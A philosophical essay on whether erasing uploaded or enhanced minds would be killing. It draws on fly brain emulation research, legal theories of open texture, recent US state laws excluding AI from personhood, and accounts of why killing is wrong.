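# Which future minds should not be killed: the moral status of uploaded and enhanced minds that do not yet exist

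## What kinds of minds are meant, and how far off they are

Nearly everyone accepts that it is wrong to kill a person, a rule people made with human beings in mind. Philosophers have since asked how it would apply to minds that do not yet exist: brains that run as software, humans altered far beyond the present range of human ability, and beings partway to becoming either.

Suppose a woman dies, and a company scans her brain in fine detail and builds a computer model that carries on her mind. The model runs on a server that her estate rents. It remembers her childhood, argues with her brother on the phone, and tells him it would like to go on. Then the estate runs out of money and the rent goes unpaid for three months. The contract lets the operator wipe the server, which holds the only copy of the model, and a technician is about to do it.

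The technician's case raises three questions. Does the thing on the server have moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake and not only because the brother would miss it? Would erasing it be killing? If so, would that killing be wrong?

In an ordinary murder the answer to all three questions is yes, so people rarely need to distinguish them. In other cases the answers can differ. A gardener who digs up a weed kills it, but few people think the weed matters for its own sake. Someone who shoots an attacker in self-defence kills a being with full moral status, and most moral traditions permit it. If the operator had kept a saved file, it would be unclear whether stopping the machine killed anyone, however much the upload mattered. The erasure could also be wrong without being a killing. If the technician burned the only surviving box of the woman's letters, that would wrong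 her brother and perhaps break a promise to her, though letters have no moral status. So if someone could prove that the upload has feelings, that would answer the first question but not the other two.

### The terms

A moral patient is a being with any degree of moral status. On most views a dog is a moral patient, since kicking it wrongs the dog itself and doesn't just upset the owner. A parked car is not one. A person, in the sense philosophers use here, is a being with the strongest protection against being killed. Everyone agrees that an ordinary adult human is a person, but there is much dispute about which properties make a being one. The word does not mean "member of the human species", so someone can hold without contradiction that the upload on the server is a person, or that a human embryo is not.

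Two properties recur in that dispute, sentience and sapience. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Sapience covers the higher mental capacities, such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. A man uses it when he changes his will because his lawyer has persuaded him to. A mouse has plenty of sentience but little sapience. Whether a machine could be sapient without being sentient is hard to judge from human experience, since healthy adults have both.

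The other terms sort minds by where they came from. An emulation is a computer model of a brain that reproduces its causal workings at some level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation can match the brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal process. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

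Nobody yet knows how detailed a brain model has to be. It may be enough to get each neuron roughly right, or the model may have to go down to single molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment.

An upload is an emulation made from one particular person and meant to continue that person's mind. The model on the server is an upload, but a generic human brain model, pooled from many donors for testing drugs, would be an emulation and not an upload. A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, including uploads and any program written from scratch that turned out to have a mind. An enhanced mind began as a human one and was altered beyond the present human range. Writers also call such minds transhuman or posthuman. A man whose implants let him follow a thousand conversations at once would have an enhanced mind. If he later moved onto a server, he would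 be an upload too, so the categories overlap.

### What the fly models contain

The best-known attempts at emulation so far concern the fruit fly. They start from a connectome, a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every fibre through the images, and people correct its mistakes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published by a research consortium in October 2024, maps the whole brain of a female fly. According to the consortium's site, FlyWire, the map contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another.

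A wiring map can't be run as a simulation until someone adds rules for how the neurons behave. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 of the fly's neurons and gave them all the same simple rule. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets. The wiring and the number of synapses in each connection were measured, but whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours comes from a computer prediction of which chemical it releases. The electrical constants come from earlier studies and are the same for every cell. The team left one number free to tune, the strength of a single synapse's effect.

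The model works well for something so crude. When Shiu and colleagues switched on its sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps a real fly extend its proboscis, the feeding tube. That neuron responded in all 100 runs with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 after they shuffled the connection strengths at random. They also used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would trigger the same movement. It predicted 11, and 10 of those did so when the team activated them with light in live flies. The wiring therefore carries information about behaviour. But the tests cover only two reflex circuits, feeding and grooming, and the model's neurons stay silent unless an experimenter stimulates them. The model also leaves out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling through which hunger or arousal changes how whole circuits respond.

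In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is now head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. In the company's video the virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean off imaginary dust, and eats.

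Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon joined the Shiu model to a published model of fly vision and a published virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals from the body to the brain model and a few commands back. A real fly has over a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses a handful of them to control things like turning, speed and grooming, and its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate fly movements, work out what the legs should do. Eon admits that the visual signals are somewhat "decorative" and hardly affect what the fly does.

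Realistic walking is weak evidence that a virtual fly emulates a fly's brain. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a nematode worm, an animal with 302 neurons, to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggests that any random network might manage as much, and that Eon had not published enough for anyone to tell whether its fly is more accurate than that. Shiu concedes in the same article that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". *Муха на экране*, a review in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, still found no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system by October 2026. The shuffling test on the feeding circuit is better evidence, but it supports a much narrower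 claim.

On 3 September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google and their partners published a larger map, of the central nervous system of a male fly. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* explains that it includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The cord matters for modelling because it carries commands to the body. The map holds about 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synapses, according to the Hungarian science site Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026).

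The map is free to download, and within days people had connected models built on it to video games. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected one to the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity works the controls. When the fly takes damage in the game, the program sends a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, describes this signal as punishing mistakes so that the network learns to survive. Qubit reports that the fly still played poorly after several thousand rounds. Another developer felt sorry for the flies and built them a heaven with meadows and endless fruit trees. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, has a nagging sense that the games are wrong, but thinks the model is unlikely to be sentient.

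The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault states in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He points out that a connectome records how many synapses join two neurons. It does not record how strong each synapse is, how much current it passes, how long the signal takes or the electrical properties of individual cells. Modellers guess these values, borrow them from other studies or fit them. Most of the demos whose code Mineault could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, was overtrained on one song and barely uses what it sees. In other projects, a flexible program added on top of the connectome does the learning, so the fly's wiring does not matter.

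These are good reasons to reject the word "uploaded". They count against "conscious" less directly, because a bad copy of a fly could in principle feel something, and philosophers dispute whether even a perfect copy would. But the pulse in the Doom game is very weak evidence of pain. In most models of this type, a dopamine cell adds up its inputs and fires by the same rule as its neighbours, and the pulse counts as a punishment only because the programmer uses it as a training signal. Wormuth doubts that his fly is conscious. In Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), he calls the idea an interesting thought experiment, since "someday, we may have something like this for the human brain."

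### Mice and people

No one has yet uploaded a human being or emulated any mammal's whole brain. No radically enhanced mind exists either, since the drugs and brain implants now in use leave people within the ordinary human range.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with some 120,000 neurons. The largest such piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked 104 of its neurons. There are bigger human models, but they rely on guesswork. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes one from Fudan University in China that simulated all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. Its wiring was extrapolated from an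 MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells.

Estimates of the time and money needed to map a mouse brain's wiring have dropped quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected a full map to take up to 17 years, with human proofreading alone costing $7–21 billion. Asimov Press now estimates about five years and $100 million, because researchers can swell brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, use protein labels to give neurons different colours, and leave much of the proofreading to software.

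That figure covers only a map, however. An emulation also requires data on how the neurons behave, and the outlook for getting those data is worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving every spike, and they expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Modellers would have to infer a mouse neuron's behaviour from its structure, a problem they have not solved even for flies.

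Eon said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. It seems safer to read this as an ambition, because the optimistic estimate gives five years for the map alone, and the funding round that Eon closed in December 2025 raised only $3.5 million.

Asimov Press expects the first human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades", not in the next few years. This is one informed writer's judgement, based on conversations with more than 50 researchers, and it depends on further breakthroughs and a great deal of money. Zanichelli and colleagues guess that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They calculate that the images for one human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about two thousand times the storage a mouse brain needs. But the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm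 map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, so human brain emulation could arrive sooner than forecast.

Even a correct forecast would give a date for a working human brain model but leave open whether the model continued anyone's mind. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly set aside consciousness and the preservation of personality, both of which the brother would want to know about before the technician wiped the server.

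## Applying a rule to cases its authors could not foresee

The brother and the technician both think it is wrong to kill a person. Until the rent went unpaid, they had no reason to suspect that they meant different things by "person". The technician might mean a living human being, while the brother might mean any being that can think about itself and make plans. A priest might mean anything that has a soul. In ordinary life the three would agree about almost every case, such as that a postman is a person and his bicycle is not.

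The definitions of "person" would give different answers for a few beings that already exist. An embryo is a living human organism but cannot plan anything, and newborn babies and people in irreversible comas raise similar problems. People have fought over such cases for decades, as one would expect if the definitions differ there. But the cases are rare enough that "do not kill persons" is a clear rule for nearly everybody, nearly all the time.

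The rule is this clear largely because the animals between humans and other apes have died out, leaving what looks like a sharp boundary. In "Gaps in the Mind" (1993), the biologist Richard Dawkins pointed out that an unbroken line of parents and children joins every living human to the ancestor humans share with chimpanzees. If a few thousand *Homo erectus* had survived on some island, courts would have had to decide long ago whether shooting one was murder.

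Engineers could fill the gap again. The woman's upload has no living body, but it makes plans, or seems to, and nobody knows what to tell the priest. The technician and the brother now give opposite answers, though neither has changed his mind. They had agreed about the earlier cases and assumed they were following the same rule.

### Poisons, kidneys and brains

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, tried to explain why evidence alone cannot end disputes like this one. He started with poison. Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are all poisons because a dose of any of them kills a person. Nobody can tell just by looking at hemlock and carrots what sort of difference makes one of them a poison, because the category depends on what happens in a human body. An experiment can still settle whether a substance is a poison, as long as everyone can tell the dead from the living.

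Yudkowsky then compared two imaginary poisons. One destroys a single kidney, and the victim lives on with the other. The second destroys nearly all of the brain but leaves enough to keep the body breathing. Most people would call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal, even though each destroys an organ and leaves a breathing body. He concluded that people draw this line because they care far more about brains than about kidneys, and not only because it helps them predict what will happen.

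This example shows less than he wanted. If a poison destroys a woman's brain, we can predict that she will never again speak, recognise her brother or go to work. We can predict very little of that sort about someone who loses one kidney. Even a scientist with no feelings about either organ would have good reason to put the two victims in different groups.

Yudkowsky's next case depends more on values. A poison liquefies most of a patient's cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that thought and perception depend on. She still breathes. If someone had removed and burned her whole brain, almost everyone would agree that she had died, even if her body kept functioning. But her brain is badly damaged but still there, so it is unclear whether the poison killed her or injured her, and whether turning off her life support would be murder. One observer may report that she cannot recognise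 herself in a mirror, and another that her cells contain human DNA. Both reports can be true, but the observers cannot settle either question until they agree on which of these facts matters.

Yudkowsky calls such a category unnatural, meaning that its boundary depends closely on what one values and not only on patterns in the world. He does not conclude that the boundary is arbitrary or that facts are useless. A brain scan matters a great deal to someone who has decided that the capacity for experience is what counts, but he can't make that decision from the scan alone.

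His patient resembles Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman who died in 2005 after about fifteen years in a vegetative state and a long court battle between her husband and her parents. The judges heard witnesses on what she would have wanted and found that she would have refused to be kept alive in that condition, so they didn't have to rule on whether she was still a person. The technician can't avoid that question in the same way. The upload has said that it wants to go on, but anyone who gives weight to its wishes already treats it as a being whose wishes count.

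On many religious views, values don't set the boundary, because a person has a certain nature whether or not anybody cares about it. The two sides in the Schiavo dispute would then have disagreed about a fact. Yudkowsky's practical lesson still applies, because a believer in souls has to say which observable signs show that a soul is present, and he can't learn that from a brain scan either.

### Open texture

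Philosophers of language had noticed part of the problem much earlier, using examples unrelated to morality. In "Verifiability" (1945), Friedrich Waismann imagined a substance that passes every known test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation, and a creature that looks like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. People who learned the words "gold" and "cat" were never taught whether to apply them in such cases. Nobody could have settled every case in advance, because there is no end to the surprises a definition would have to cover.

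Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people hesitate over whether to apply it to actual piles of sand, and they could fix that by agreeing on a number of grains. "Gold" has open texture because no definition can cover every possible discovery, even though people use the word without hesitating.

Chemists can still choose whichever classification best predicts how the strange metal will behave. Waismann's idea of open texture explains why "person" gives no clear answer for an upload. Yudkowsky's argument adds that neuroscientists can't extend "person" as chemists would extend "gold", because the brother needs to know whether the technician may wipe the server, not how it will behave.

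The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea of open texture to law. In a 1958 article he considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it's unclear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he gave two reasons why lawmakers can't remove the doubt in advance. They don't know what the future will bring, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. The people who banned vehicles had weighed quiet in the park against the convenience of drivers, but not against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so a judge has no earlier decision to apply.

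Hart's second reason is the harder one to overcome for uploads. Even if better brain science showed us exactly what happens on the server, we couldn't learn from it what the people who first condemned murder wanted done about servers, because they never had a view.

### Four ways to extend the rule

Somebody still has to decide about the woman's upload. They could apply a fixed definition, compare the upload with clear cases, ask what the rule is for, or leave the matter to later judges.

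A fixed definition is the easiest for the technician to use. If only members of *Homo sapiens* are persons, he may wipe the server, since the upload has no cells and belongs to no species. If a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same self at different times, as John Locke proposed in 1694, he probably may not. Choosing between the two is hard because people could check their definitions only against the beings they knew, mostly humans, animals and tools, and many rival definitions would have passed the same check. Someone could have written "human being" or "self-aware being" and hardly noticed the difference, so the upload's fate would depend on an arbitrary choice of words.

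The technician could instead ask how closely the upload resembles clear cases of persons. The legal researcher Sebastian Sethe took roughly this approach in a 2005 lecture, published in *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (Sethe, Yudkowsky and Sega, 2006). He asks for evidence that a candidate, such as "the newly digitized brain", is at least "confusingly close" to what people normally encounter as a person. He also thinks that personhood comes in degrees and compares it with maturity, noting that a 14-year-old in Britain may make some life-and-death medical decisions but may not vote.

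The woman's upload does well on this test, but unfortunately so does a chatbot trained on her diary, as long as her brother mistakes it for her. The result also depends on which similarities one counts. The upload resembles the dead woman in how it talks and what it recalls, but it resembles the operator's accounting software in what it runs on and how easily someone could copy it.

Yudkowsky describes the same weakness in a machine that learns from examples. Programmers show an AI many paperclips, along with near misses such as staples, until it sorts them as the programmers would. They don't think to include a paperclip the size of a molecule, so the examples don't determine whether the AI will count it as a paperclip. Humans also learned the word "person" from examples, none of which was an upload.

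Sethe's proposal could permit or forbid the erasure, depending on which of his terms is applied. He thinks that if a fair assessment finds that an entity has some direct mental potential, or is likely to have aims, people should not "maliciously thwart it". The technician is clearing the server only because a customer hasn't paid, so he acts without malice and this wording may not forbid what he does. But Sethe also describes his approach as "non-malfeasance", or doing no harm, which would probably forbid the erasure.

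The third approach is to ask what the rule is for. Hart's critic Lon Fuller argued in 1958 that even the clearest words depend on purpose. Suppose some veterans want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the ban on vehicles was probably not meant to keep out memorials. For the upload, this approach disregards incidental details of the rule's wording and the upload's material. If the rule against killing protects beings that want to go on living, and the upload really wants to, the rule covers it. If the rule exists to keep peace among neighbours who could otherwise kill one another, an upload that can't attack anybody has a weaker claim to protection.

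When the victim is human, the two purposes almost always lead to the same verdict, so people rarely have to choose between them. We have no record of why people first adopted the rule against killing, and philosophers still disagree about why killing is wrong. Appealing to the rule's purpose therefore can't settle the technician's case by itself. But it helps show what the brother and the technician disagree about, which a definition or a list of similarities can hide.

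The remaining option is to wait and let a judge decide when a case arises. A judge who could question the upload and its engineers would know far more than anyone who guesses in advance. But the technician is about to wipe the only copy, so a ruling next month would come too late unless someone orders the operator to keep the data until then. Somebody also has to bring the case, and the upload may be unable to sue unless a court already treats it as a legal person. The brother could perhaps sue over the contract, but then the court would rule on the contract rather than the upload's status. A judge who did rule on its status would still have to rely on a definition, a likeness or a purpose. Courts may also be unwilling to decide. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes American courts as repeatedly saying that legislatures should decide whether nonhuman beings are persons.

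### Words for things that nobody has built

"Transhuman" is harder to apply than "vehicle" because there are no agreed examples of transhumans, whereas Hart could compare a toy car with real vehicles. The word gets its meaning from forecasts, and forecasters have used it very differently. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, counted prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications and in vitro fertilisation among the signs of a transhuman. By that list, millions of people are now transhuman, but nobody thinks that a person's artificial hip affects whether killing them is murder.

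Other writers set a much higher threshold. In 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as healthy lifespan, far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. This definition is clearer, but who meets it depends on the date used for comparison. A man who stayed healthy until 200 would be posthuman by the standards of 2008, but ordinary by the standards of his own time if everyone around him did the same.

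People can also apply a word for a predicted technology to something that doesn't fit it, as Eon Systems did when it called its fly "uploaded". If a statute protected "uploads" without defining them, a company's marketing could influence whom the law covered. The word "transhuman" combines long life, high intelligence and machine parts, which may not arrive together. It seems wiser to write a rule about properties, such as the ability to suffer or to plan, than about the technology expected to produce them.

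Even a rule about properties has to be tested on imagined cases, and a short description of a case leaves out most of the facts. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes made this objection in *Real People* (1988). She argued that a good thought experiment in physics fixes its background conditions. Someone who imagines a slope without friction knows what she has removed and can leave the other laws alone. Philosophers who imagine people splitting in two like amoebas don't know what else would have to change. They leave out how often people split, whether people can see it coming, and what happens to marriages, debts and prison sentences. The reader's verdict may depend on these details, so he fills them in from the world he knows. Wilkes preferred to study puzzling real cases, such as patients in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

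The story of the woman's upload has gaps of the same kind. Saying that the model "remembers her childhood" suggests that somebody is there to remember it, but a chatbot might describe that childhood in similar sentences. The story also leaves open whether the model feels anything, whether it can form new memories or resets every morning, whether the woman agreed to the scan, and whether such models are rare or common. Many people would change their verdict if one of these facts changed.

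The best reply to Wilkes is to judge a model that feels pain, wants to continue and exists in only one copy, and then change those facts one at a time instead of settling for a single verdict. If the verdict changes when the model no longer feels anything, it depended on feeling. A verdict that stays the same through most of the changes deserves more trust than a first reaction. Engineers can also supply some of the missing background, such as what an upload would cost to run, because uploads are, as far as anyone knows, merely technically impossible. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), separated such cases from deeply impossible ones, which would break the laws of nature.

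This reply doesn't fully answer Wilkes. Nobody can say how people would feel about uploads after living beside them for fifty years, and adding technical detail to the story won't change that. Conditional verdicts about one server seem usable, but confident intuitions about a society with billions of uploads deserve much less weight.

### A definition for counting

Some people have already had to write definitions. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, needed one in order to forecast how many digital minds there will be by 2050. Shiller, who works at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts a computer system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five traits:

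- consistent goals
- a stable personality
- the ability to navigate an environment and deal with what is in it
- the ability to learn and change
- general intelligence

A system need not have all five, and for goals Shiller expressly accepts the appearance of having them.

He also gives a formula for how "minded" a system is. A system gets one, two or three points for each trait. He squares the total, because he thinks the traits matter more in combination, and then divides by 225, the square of the highest possible total.

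This wording would cover an upload of a citizen. Shiller's fuller definition refers to computer systems, and an upload is one, though his summary refers to "AI systems", which leaves some room for doubt. If the woman's upload works as described, it would earn all 15 points and score 100 percent. If the operator froze its memory so that it could no longer learn, it would fall to 13 points and 75 percent.

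The definition would also cover many other systems. A companion app with a steady manner, a long memory and web access could score nearly as high as the upload. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, and in his median case he expects most of them to be virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. Anyone who used his five traits to define "person" might have to treat the closure of a popular online game as mass killing.

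The list could also exclude too much. An accurate upload of a man with advanced dementia might have no steady goals, learn nothing new and get lost in every virtual room, but still be able to suffer. If it rated low on all five traits, it would earn five points, or 11 percent, the same as a thermostat with the lowest rating on each.

None of this counts against Shiller's forecast. He chose visible traits because they are easier to identify than moral status and will probably shape how the public reacts. His list is a reasonable tool for counting systems that people may come to treat as minds, but he didn't design it to decide which of them it is permissible to erase.

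### Definitions for keeping things out

By June 2026, at least nine US states had introduced or enacted laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That count includes North Dakota, where legislators dropped the ban from the bill and passed only a general definition of "person", as Liebman explains.

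Legal personhood differs from moral personhood. A corporation is a legal person, but dissolving one is not murder, and a law can protect dogs from cruelty without making them legal persons. The exact wording still matters to the brother, because a court that is not allowed to recognise the upload as a legal person would find it hard to treat its erasure as homicide.

Idaho acted first, in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars "artificial intelligence", "inanimate objects", nonhuman animals and "environmental elements" from receiving personhood, but defines none of these terms. The brother's lawyer could argue that the upload's intelligence is not artificial, since the company copied it from a citizen and only the hardware was designed. The operator's lawyer could reply that any intelligence running on a server is artificial, and that the server is an inanimate object in any case.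 Both arguments are reasonable, so the upload falls in Hart's penumbra.

The purpose of the Idaho law doesn't help much with the copied mind of a dead Idahoan, which raises a different issue from those its sponsor had raised. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop campaigners from winning legal rights for animals and natural resources, the Associated Press reported in *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* (East Idaho News). According to Liebman, Nichols also warned her colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

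Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and other governmental bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing, from artificial intelligence to weather. Liebman reports that its sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, told a committee that it identified personhood as "a human being, and that's it". But the text only lists exclusions and never states that only human beings qualify. The last item excludes nonhuman members of any "taxonomic domain", and biologists use such domains to classify organisms, not computer files. An upload therefore falls under the ban only if it counts as artificial intelligence or an inanimate object, and Utah defines neither term. Brooks's stated aim would exclude the upload, but a judge who followed only the wording could rule either way.

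The Utah wording poses a different risk for enhanced minds because it defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*. If engineers altered a family so much over several generations that biologists assigned its members to a new species, the last exclusion would apply to them, however well they could reason. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that both states also have laws declaring embryos to be people. Neither state, then, seems to use present mental ability as its test.

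Tennessee law leaves the brother much less room. The bill tracker FastDemocracy records that an act of April 2026 excludes AI, software programs, algorithms, computer hardware and machines of any type from the word "person" in the state's code. The wording comes from the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025). It would exclude an upload, which is a software program even if it is also something more.

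The Ohio General Assembly's proposed *H. B. No. 469* goes further still. It would define AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and that produces its outputs by computation. The brother's lawyer could object that the upload has such functions and doesn't merely simulate them. A court would probably reject this, since the definition covers "other computational methods" and sets no limit on where the software came from. The bill would declare these systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. It would also bar them from owning property, so the woman's upload could not inherit her money and use it to pay its own rent.

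The declaration about sentience is the most sweeping part of the bill. A state that only denied legal personhood to uploads could still protect them from cruelty, as it protects dogs. Ohio would find that harder if its law defined them as unable to suffer. Representative Claggett, the sponsor, mainly wants courts to blame the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind" (News From The States). The bill's separate liability clauses could achieve this without the declaration. Claggett also appeals to *imago dei*, the doctrine that humans bear the image of God, but it isn't obvious what that implies for a copy of a human mind. In April 2026 the Ohio House still listed the bill as in committee.

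These laws and bills all name things that are not persons. In another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a test for nonpersons may leave any number of doubtful cases open but must never classify a person as a nonperson. He admitted that he had no useful test that met this condition. The Tennessee and Ohio wordings would fail this condition as soon as one upload was a person in the moral sense. A narrower law could exclude the chatbots and business software that worried legislators and leave the status of copied brains undecided.

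The laws could also provide for their own reconsideration. Tony Rost found in his Regulatory Review article that none of them has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. He suggests that a ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or that a review could be triggered if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Utah has meanwhile ruled out reconsideration by the courts, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, is suing, arguing that the legislature has taken away judges' power to interpret the law.

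Rost's proposals would combine a fixed definition with a later decision, which seems better than either alone, but they would still leave legislators with the difficulty Yudkowsky described. If a scientific panel reported that an upload forms memories, avoids damage and plans for next year, legislators would have to decide which of those findings, if any, should stop the technician.

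## Why killing is wrong, and whom each explanation protects

Legislators need to know why killing is wrong before they can decide which findings should stop the technician from deleting the upload. If killing is wrong because the victim loses years of good life, a scientific panel should find out whether the upload has good years ahead of it. If it is wrong because the victim wanted to live, the panel should find out whether the upload wants to live.

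In *Why Abortion is Immoral* (1989), Don Marquis argued that killing is wrong mainly because of its effect on the victim. Killing may brutalise the killer, but only because he gets used to doing something terrible, so brutalisation can't be what makes killing terrible. Killing also grieves the victim's friends, but killing a hermit is wrong too. Likewise, an upload with no brother to miss it would have as good a claim not to be killed as an upload with one.

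Philosophers have proposed at least five explanations of why killing is wrong. All five cover a healthy adult, who has years ahead of her, feels tied to them, wants them, can reason about them and has abilities to lose. An upload or an emulated mouse may have only some of these features.

### The years the victim would have had

In "Death" (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that death is bad for the person who dies because of the good things she would otherwise have had, even though she never experiences the loss. Marquis used the same idea to explain why killing is wrong. He assumes that it is wrong to kill people like us, mainly because of what it does to the victim. Killing takes away all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of her life, including some she doesn't value yet but would have come to value. He concludes that there is a strong presumption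 against killing any being with such a future.

The argument doesn't depend on species. Marquis says it would be wrong to kill creatures from another planet whose futures were like ours. An upload that would otherwise go on making plans and maintaining relationships seems to qualify too, if it has experiences. Marquis doesn't say what makes a future sufficiently like ours, so it's unclear which animals the argument covers.

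We can write the loss as a sum, where v₁ is the good in the victim's next year, v₂ the good in the year after that, and so on:

loss = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …

If each good year of experience counts as 1, a woman killed with 40 good years left loses 40. An upload that runs at 1,000 times human speed and is killed with 10 calendar years left loses 1,000 × 10 = 10,000.

The second figure counts the years the upload would experience rather than calendar years. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think this "subjective time" is the right measure of what a mind gains from longer life. That seems correct, since a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's has a thousand years of thoughts in one calendar year. But those years may not be as good as human years. At that speed, a one-hour phone call with the brother would last almost six weeks for the upload, which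 would spend most of that time waiting for his next word. If each of its years were only a tenth as good as a human year, it would lose the equivalent of 1,000 human years.

Either way, the sum gives implausible results if it measures how wrong a killing is. On the original figures, wiping the upload would be 250 times as bad as murdering the woman, and murdering a pensioner would be a fairly minor crime. Norcross (1990) points out in *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception* that if the central wrong in killing is the loss of the victim's future, then killing someone who was about to die anyway does not involve that wrong.

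In reply, Marquis says he claims only that a valuable future is enough to make killing seriously wrong. He allows that some people in nursing homes may have no such future and that killing them may still be wrong for other reasons. He also never says that the wrong increases with the number of years lost. This answers the objection but limits what his argument can show. The technician can conclude that he mustn't wipe a mind with a long, good future, but not that he may wipe a mind without one.

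### How closely the victim is tied to those years

If death is bad in proportion to the amount of good life it takes away, the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, Jeff McMahan finds this deeply implausible because it would make the death of a fetus a greater misfortune than the death of a child or a young adult.

His alternative starts from a case of Derek Parfit's. A man is dying, and his two identical brothers have lost their cerebral hemispheres. A surgeon puts one half of the man's brain into each brother's head. He would have survived if only one half had been transplanted, but now two people wake up, and he can't be both of them. Parfit concluded that the man no longer exists, yet has kept most of what mattered to him in staying alive. So he has reason to care about a future life because certain ties connect him to it, whether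 or not it will strictly be his. Whoever lives that life may remember his past, for example, or keep one of his beliefs, or satisfy a desire he formed years ago.

Such ties can be strong or weak, whereas a future person either is or isn't me. McMahan therefore makes the strength of someone's interest in a future good depend both on how large the good is and on how strongly she is tied to herself at that later time. He gives no formula, but the simplest one multiplies each year's good by a number c between 0, for no tie, and 1, for a full tie:

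loss = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …

If the woman's ties stay at full strength, she loses 40. If they weaken by 2 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, she loses about 28. If the fast upload drifts at the same rate per subjective year, it loses about 50, because its distant years count for almost nothing. Its loss is then less than twice the woman's, down from 250 times hers on the plain sum. An upload that didn't drift at all would still lose the full 10,000.

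The discount matters most for a mind that keeps rewriting itself. If its tie to its future halves each year, the loss it suffers by being killed is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds the value of two good years, even if it would have had a million.

That figure may be too low for a mind that changes according to plan. McMahan counts forming a desire and later satisfying it as a psychological connection, so a mind that rewrites itself into the mathematician it has always wanted to be keeps a connection that a mind altered at random would lose. Halving works best for a mind that discards its aims along with everything else.

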